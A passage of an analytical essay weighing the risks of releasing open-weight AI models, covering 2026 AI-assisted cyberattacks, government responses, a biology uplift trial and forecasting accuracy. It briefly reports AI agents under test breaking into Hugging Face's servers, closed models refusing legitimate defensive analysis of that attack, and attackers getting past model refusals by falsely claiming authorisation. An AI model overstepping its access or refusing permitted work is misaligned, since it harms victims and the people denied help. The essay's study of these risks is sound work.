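|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 45% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 91% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 55% | 33% |

Alexander doesn't give values for *r* or *T*, and both are hard to estimate. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold effect takes about nine doublings, so AI would have to double the effect of attacks every four months for *T* to be three years, or every 40 days for *T* to be one year.

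His first answer, that attempts will become more frequent, helps his case more if progress is slow. If the rate rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 attempts a year, the chance of at least one attempt during the rise would be 78% if it took three years and 39% if it took one.

The low death toll of past attacks is less reassuring than Alexander suggests. If AI doubled the effect of an attack that would have killed nobody, the death toll would still be zero, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. Investigators also could not infer AI's help from a mailing that killed two people instead of one, since the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans without it. They would need the attacker's computer or a record of his conversations.

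The developer of a closed model may have that record. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it banned and reported the accounts. Since nobody monitors open models in this way, *q* is probably lowest for the models Alexander's argument is about.

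A warning could also come from a closed model. The programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen at a leading closed lab, and points out that open models usually appear after closed ones of similar ability. If so, governments might learn of a danger before any open model posed it. But he also thinks the real risk is that someone leaks a closed model's weights, and then the warning might come too late.

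More fundamentally, a small attack and a catastrophe may differ in kind, not just in size. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so AI could make anthrax attacks much deadlier without bringing anyone closer to causing a pandemic. Someone who used a model to make a contagious virus might fail completely or kill a great many people, with little in between, so the first attack anyone noticed could be the catastrophe.

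### How quickly governments react

Even a clear warning is useful only if governments act on it. They have reacted to fake nudes both slowly and quickly.

For years the harm from nonconsensual sexual deepfakes was spread across many tools and victims, and the response was slow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, almost six years after the DeepNude app appeared in 2019 and 33 months after Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022.

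The reaction to the misuse of Grok, which began in late December 2025, was much faster. *International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery* (Hancock, 2026) describes action on three continents within a single week in January. Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok at once because they already had the power to block a website. The American action was only a letter from three senators asking Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores.

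Grok was an unusually easy target for governments, though. One company ran it on its own servers and published many of the results on its own social network, so they knew whom to threaten and what to block. After an attack with an open model, there might be no service to shut down. The fastest reaction in the record was to a closed model, so it is weak evidence that governments could act as quickly against an open one. New legislation took longer even in this case. The EU's ban on nudification tools only applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the misuse began.

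In the model, these delays greatly reduce the chance that a warning comes in time. In the most favourable row of the table, with 0.8 attempts a year and three years between modest and extreme uplift, the chance of a recognised warning is 70%. If a government needs eleven months to act, the warning has to come in the first 25 months, and the chance of that is 57%. If it needs 33 months, the warning has to come in the first three months, and the chance falls to about 10%.

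Governments would probably act faster over deaths from anthrax than they did over fake nudes, and Alexander's examples of 9/11 and Covid are better guides to how they would respond to deaths. He also cites the reaction to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, draws the opposite lesson from that reaction. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he agrees that smaller disasters would probably come first if the danger doesn't arrive too suddenly. But he thinks governments are unlikely to react seriously until people get badly hurt, and that the response to the Hugging Face attack confirmed this.

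Congress produced a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. Mowshowitz notes that it leaves out open-weight models, which cannot have a kill switch. A warning sign from a closed model may therefore lead to rules that work only for closed models.

### What a ban could still prevent

No ban can retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. Something similar happened with ARTEX, a program that lets language models carry out cyberattacks. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because people were misusing it, but copies, including a commercial edition, still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

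A ban could still stop the release of more capable models, which is enough for Alexander's argument. If the warning came from a model that gave attackers modest help, and governments promptly banned the next one, attackers would be left with the older model. They might get somewhat more out of it by writing better software around it, but they couldn't easily make it much more capable.

But the ban would have to come before the dangerous release. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, published major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. At one release every six months, Moonshot would publish one more major model before a ban that took 11 months, and five more before a ban that took 33 months.

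It would also have to apply in the right country. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and an American ban on using them wouldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing one or an attacker elsewhere from downloading it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Limits on access to computing power could lengthen *T*, which would make a timely warning more likely. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.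 Such a rule does not affect models that already exist.

### The cyberattacks of 2026

Cyberattacks are the best available test of Alexander's prediction. They could do damage on a national scale, as a biological attack could, but people attempt hundreds of them a year. With that many attempts, at least one smaller attack would almost certainly come first as a warning, so the argument depends almost entirely on how people react to it.

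The attacks looked unimpressive in May, when the DeepSeek agent failed in all its autonomous attempts. The case is also poor evidence about open weights, because Unit 42 found that the hacker had used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, where DeepSeek could in principle have seen and refused the requests. OpenAI's safety systems did disable an account that OpenAI believes belonged to the same campaign.

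By late summer the attackers were more successful. Many used Cairn, an open-source program that repeatedly has a language model choose a step, carry it out and record the result. Unit 42 found that Chinese-speaking attackers, probably one person or a small team, had used it against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They broke in or took data at 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). They got access to more than a million members' records at an American teachers' union.

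These attackers used open-weight models from Z.AI and DeepSeek, and neither model refused after being falsely told that the work was authorised. The attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old security holes. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex.

In September, agents running on Cairn spent nearly a day failing to break into servers at East Asian universities, then found a previously unreported security hole in a medical imaging program. They used it to write files to the server within about 11 minutes. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) doesn't name the model, so it may not have been an open one. The article also describes a campaign in which criminals used Cairn and two similar programs against online shops, compromising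 at least 27 companies and stealing more than 600,000 payment card records.

In October a Chinese-linked group used ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in under two weeks. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had broken into nine of them. Success rates in these cases range from under 5% to more than half, but the targets and definitions of success differ too much to show a trend.

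The cases don't show how much open weights contributed either. CrowdStrike also found that four groups active between May and August used Anthropic's closed Claude models as well as DeepSeek, mostly in older versions, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. All four had left their systems exposed on the internet, as had the hacker with the DeepSeek agent and the operator in the university attacks, so researchers may be seeing mostly careless attackers, even in a field where many companies look for attacks.

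Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher, called the ARTEX attacks his team studied "a warning shot" from unskilled hackers. The American government's response has been mild so far. In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but they had stopped short of restricting the models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Two Republican committee chairmen in the House wanted a ban in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Neither measure would stop attackers from using the models. Alexander predicted that a ban would come only after billions of dollars in damage. He may still be right, but dozens of break-ins have not led to one.

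China has done more. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba then released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring a committee's approval before it releases the weights of any model that matches or exceeds the best open model in a risk area. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

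These steps are the best evidence for Alexander's view, because China and its developers took them without waiting for a catastrophe. But the motive may be partly strategic. An analyst at TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as assets to keep under control.

Alexander's argument also works only if the response to hacking reduces the risk from biology. Withholding a model's weights would limit both risks, but removing hacking material from the training data would leave the biology material in. DeepSeek's policy covers chemical and biological risks too, which is some sign that concern about one danger can spread to another.

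### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

Closed models are usually ahead of open ones, so defenders can use them to find and fix security holes before attackers can exploit those holes with open models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

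AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the real gap between open and closed models may be slightly shorter.

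Later results are mixed, and the lag varies a lot between tasks. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had announced only in April. But The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated attacks run by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

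When patching is slow, many servers can still be vulnerable by the time open models catch up with closed ones a few months later. Suppose a closed model finds a hole in 10,000 servers, a patch comes out immediately, and half of the remaining servers get it every two months. After four months, 2,500 servers are still vulnerable. After seven months there are about 900, and after ten months about 300. Each extra month of lag reduces the number of targets, but an attacker who can cheaply try every server needs only a few vulnerable ones. Attempts are also getting cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

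The lag also helps only defenders who can use the better model. Anthropic gives Mythos to selected organisations, and antirez complains that volunteers who maintain open-source software outside such programmes can't find all the bugs they otherwise could. After the July break-in, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they misclassified the work as hacking, so it used open-weight models instead. Defenders without special access may have to wait for the open release before they can start, and by then attackers have the same model.

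Many of the organisations attacked in 2026 had left old security flaws unpatched and kept weak passwords, problems they could have fixed without AI. A few months' notice of a new danger would probably not have changed that, though large software companies and well-run banks can do much more with such notice.

AISI warns against applying its estimate to other fields, and open models may not be equally far behind in biology. If they were, four to seven months might be long enough for DNA suppliers to tighten their checks on customers, but it would be far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

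## Forecasts of misuse and how they have fared

Governments can't calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the harms so far, so they have to rely largely on people's judgement to estimate it. Some earlier warnings about misuse are now old enough to check, and their accuracy gives some idea of how good that judgement is.

### Four earlier warnings

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, partly because it feared people would use them to produce misinformation. In 2022 Casper, Christoffersen and Yew warned about sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion. RAND reported in 2023 that chatbots might soon help people plan biological attacks. In January 2024, with elections due in many countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was making it worse.

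| Who and when | What they predicted | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | People would use GPT-2 to produce misinformation | Far more capable open models followed, with no evidence that they persuaded voters on a large scale | Mostly wrong |
| Casper and colleagues, 2022 | Open image models would make sexual deepfakes of real people easier and more common | Nudification became a mass-market service | Right |
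| RAND, 2023 | Chatbots might soon close the knowledge gaps that had defeated earlier biological attackers | No known attack, and no significant benefit in RAND's own later test | Unresolved |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | False information amplified by AI could destabilize societies | AI fakes appeared in many elections but had much less effect than people feared | Mostly wrong for elections |

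The evidence on elections comes largely from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a review by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It covers all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to hire a video editor or voice actor to make similar material without AI. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that people used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content in the American election.

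Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, although it covers a longer period. And at a few hundred dollars each, a thousand fakes would be expensive. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the street magician who cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall needed only 20 minutes and $1. Still, nobody repeated the stunt. The consultant who had hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

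That example fits the explanation in *Generative Propaganda* (2025). *Generative Propaganda* found that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. Kapoor and Narayanan put more emphasis on distribution, since AI makes a false story easier to write but doesn't make anyone read it. If the first explanation is right, the elections saw little AI deception partly because laws that apply to the people using AI deterred it, at least among professionals with a reputation to lose.

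The biological warning is harder to assess. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes two early exercises. In the first, by Soice and colleagues in 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to see how much the chatbots could help them plan a biological attack. RAND then ran a better test with 45 participants, randomly giving some groups the internet and a language model and others only the internet. The plans from the groups with a model did not score significantly higher. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots of the time already helped greatly with planning. The result is weak evidence about later models, and the study didn't test whether anyone could carry out a plan.

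Casper, Christoffersen and Yew correctly predicted that simpler interfaces and better models would make it easier to create intimate deepfakes, and that video generators would follow. When they wrote, people were already making pornography with Stable Diffusion, and Reddit had banned several forums devoted to it. They were also right to emphasize this danger. They worried about disinformation too, but they considered intimate deepfakes the most striking problem and complained that politicians and researchers were paying more attention to fake news, which threatened the powerful.

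### Whether earlier fears "came and went"

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that earlier alarms, over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, "came and went". This is a fair summary for misinformation. It is less convincing for biology, because OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so the years after 2023 can't show what would have happened if it had. Public alarm can also fade without anyone refuting the warning. Lambert accepts that the fear about image models came true.

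Three of the four warnings have more or less resolved, and one of those three was right. A forecaster who started with no opinion about how often such warnings come true, and treated these three as a random sample, would give the next one a 40% chance. The 95% interval runs from 7% to 81%, so the estimate is almost useless. The sample also isn't random. Newspapers predicted a flood of misinformation when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and counting that warning as wrong would lower the estimate to 33%, although it repeats the GPT-2 warning for a newer model.

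The reasons forecasts came true or failed are more informative than the number that did. People who wanted fake nudes had mostly lacked the skill or time to make them, and image models removed the need for both. Propagandists could already write lies easily, but they lacked an audience that would see and believe them. Lambert similarly writes that misinformation "had different bottlenecks". A new warning therefore deserves more credence if the model removes the obstacle that has been holding people back. This explanation is based on only a few cases and benefits from hindsight, but researchers can test it.

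A model can itself do much of the work of hacking, but how much it helps with a biological attack depends on whether would-be attackers mainly lack information, which a chatbot can provide, or practical skill and materials.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on practical skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

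The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous content, so in this respect the trial is a better guide to open models than a test of an ordinary chatbot.

The tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five without them (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

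The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may have had no effect or even modestly hindered novices, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely for these users and models.

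Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

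Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants could use the models only during sessions, had four hours of training in using them, and had no specialised biology software built on top of them. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to be public. In other ways the trial was easier than real life, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate exercises. The trial also included no experienced biologists. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient.

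### What forecasters expected

The trial also made it possible to check forecasts about biological risk soon after they were made. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were in: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

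| Median forecast | Success with internet only | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group of forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the most. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but the typical forecaster clearly expected the models to help far more than they did.

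The same people also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the median was 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked what people would think if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and only 5% without. The median outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory skill would therefore only slightly more than double the risk. As a rough interpretation, suppose that a share *s* of the 0.3% comes from people whose chance of success would rise fivefold, and the rest stays the same. Then

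0.3 × (1 − *s*) + 0.3 × 5*s* = 0.7

and *s* is one third. The forecasters answered as if most of the risk came from accidents, from people who are already skilled, or from obstacles that better laboratory skill wouldn't remove.

Forecasts in an earlier survey by the same institute were wrong in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing problems in experiments. Most participants expected an AI system to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

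Forecasters thus expected models to pass the written test about five years later than they did, and expected models that could pass it to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did. The first group's forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 would rise to about 1.5% once o3 passed the test, but the second group, forecasting several months later, put it at 0.3%. The groups had different members and answered slightly different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Another possible explanation is that people say a milestone would alarm them, then find reasons to stay calm when it arrives.

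The first survey is one of the few that covered closed weights. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place. The package made DNA screening compulsory and required the most capable models to stay closed, with protections against users tricking them into giving harmful answers. The experts evidently thought that policy could prevent most of the added risk, but the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from closed weights and how much from the screening.

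### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out that its new closed model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or similar weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He estimated that releasing the weights of models with that ability would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed with good safeguards.

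The estimate relies on roughly four assumptions:

1. The model really can give amateurs significant help with a biological weapon.
2. Closed models with good safeguards would mostly prevent this help, while open models would not.
3. At least a few slightly competent people would try, so release would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".
4. Such a pandemic would kill about 30 million people, as Greenblatt estimates COVID-19 did.

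An extra 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people is 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of Greenblatt's total of 100,000. To reach that total, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to be deadlier. Greenblatt mentions that some pandemics could be much worse than others and that a well-publicized early attack might inspire imitators. Either could make up the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation. The 100,000 is also an average over many years. At 0.33%, a pandemic that kills 30 million people would happen about once every 300 years, and most years would have no deaths from one.

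Very little in this estimate comes from realized harms. It uses the toll of COVID-19, which was neither an attack nor a result of AI. The rarity of past bioterrorism constrains the third assumption, and one commenter objected that terrorists have long ignored simple ways of killing large numbers of people. Another thought that 0.1% was too low. The record of open models supports part of the second assumption, since people do remove refusals from text models. The calculation does not depend on how many people have made fake nudes.

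More data on harm from AI might not help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that researchers have fitted trends to deaths from terrorism, but AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to do this reliably. A trend would also describe today's technology, while people are mostly worried about future technology.

The laboratory trial bears on the first assumption. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, with enough effort to bring out its abilities, was already above the danger threshold in AI companies' own safety policies. Participants in the trial had access to o3 and gained little, which is some evidence that it was below the threshold, at least for novices. The trial doesn't contradict his figure of 100,000, because that figure applies only to models above the threshold.

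The expected number of deaths depends heavily on the assumed death toll. In the institute's first survey, the milestone raised the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points, several times Greenblatt's increase. At the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths, that adds only 1,200 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's total is more than 80 times as high because he assumes a COVID-sized pandemic. Both estimates could be right, since the survey covers every epidemic above its minimum, including some that might kill tens of millions.

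Greenblatt doesn't want people like him to campaign against releasing these models, even though he values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. He is more worried about AI systems escaping human control, which he considers about 30% likely. He thinks open models probably reduce that risk enough to outweigh the deaths, because they let outside researchers study AI and make the public more aware of what it can do. He still calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and won't campaign for release either. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, which would make the benefit much smaller. Greenblatt also thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level.

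### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. They argue this mainly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their blog, AI as Normal Technology. The essay is about the risk of AI causing human extinction, but much of its argument also applies to catastrophic misuse.

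They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is to rely on forecasters' own judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

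A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimates of very unlikely events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Such errors barely change the average score, so reliably showing that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first of these rules also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side.

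Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom, such as by limiting open models, because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Biological misuse is somewhat easier to forecast than extinction, because there have been real biological attacks and laboratory accidents, and a trial can measure how much models help novices. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of measurable milestones such as a trial's results. The laboratory trial supports their suspicion that experts tend to overestimate danger, and their view that trained forecasters do better than specialists. But the probability that matters most for policy, that of a major outbreak, is still a guess. Before forecasters in the second survey saw the trial's results, the middle half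 of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range became much narrower afterwards, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people with little evidence may simply converge on a published number.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone who takes a position on policy is already making a forecast, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that a number at least makes the forecast clear. A number also lets others see how someone's view changes. Metaculus's users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and about 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspaper articles were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good defence of forecasting in general, but the invasion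 question had an answer within three months, and the example doesn't show that anyone can tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%.

Aryeh Englander made a sharper objection in a comment on the essay on the blog, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, would make things worse. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour either side. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a more modest defence of the forecasts of biological catastrophe it used from the same 2022 tournament. It concedes that the forecasts may be wrong and that the experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially, but considers the forecasts probably the best available.

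The objection is strongest against anyone who quotes a single figure, such as 0.3% or 100,000 deaths, as if it were a measurement. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the risk, because a decision to release a model also depends on a guess about how dangerous it is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Screening DNA orders is probably one such policy. Deciding whether to release a model's weights is harder, because the right answer can differ between the lowest and highest estimates.

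### Who has to prove what

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait for conclusive evidence. The wait could be long in biology, because studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare, expensive and legally constrained, and some developers withhold their results.

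Open weights make the dilemma worse because nobody can undo a release, whereas a company that keeps a model closed this year can still publish it next year. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this difference can matter.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and a government values each life at $5 million, within the range that Greenblatt uses. The loss would be $50 trillion. If releasing a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year, release breaks even when it adds a yearly risk of

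$50 billion / $50 trillion = 0.1%

Suppose two officials agree that the model is equally likely to add 0.01% or 0.17% a year. The average is 0.09%, just below the break-even point. The expected loss is $45 billion a year, so release is worth a net $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over ten years, ignoring discounting. The first official favours release.

The second official wants to keep the model closed for a year while researchers find out which of the two risks is the true one. If the risk is 0.01%, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and releasing the model for the remaining nine years is worth 9 × $45 billion, or $405 billion. If the risk is 0.17%, the model stays closed and the value is zero. The average of the two values is about $203 billion, or four times the value of releasing the model now.

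| Policy over ten years | If nobody can undo a release | If the developer could withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $50 billion | $208 billion |
| Test for a year, then decide | $203 billion | $203 billion |

If the developer could withdraw the model, releasing it immediately and running the tests in the meantime would be slightly better than waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends entirely on the release being permanent, and the officials can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait.

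The first official may have good reasons not to wait. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting only gives up a year of benefits, which lowers the value from $50 billion to $45 billion. A trial with nine successes among 153 people might well not change anyone's forecast. Waiting is also pointless if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, because the risk will arrive anyway. The officials might also disagree about the benefits. If these were $40 billion a year instead of $50 billion, the break-even risk would be 0.08%, and releasing the model now would do more harm than good on the same forecast.

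When a test could settle within a year whether a model is safe, and no equivalent model is available, it makes sense to ask the developer for evidence of safety before release. When similar weights are already public, or no feasible test would change anyone's mind, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to keep the model closed, and they should have to explain what a delay would achieve.
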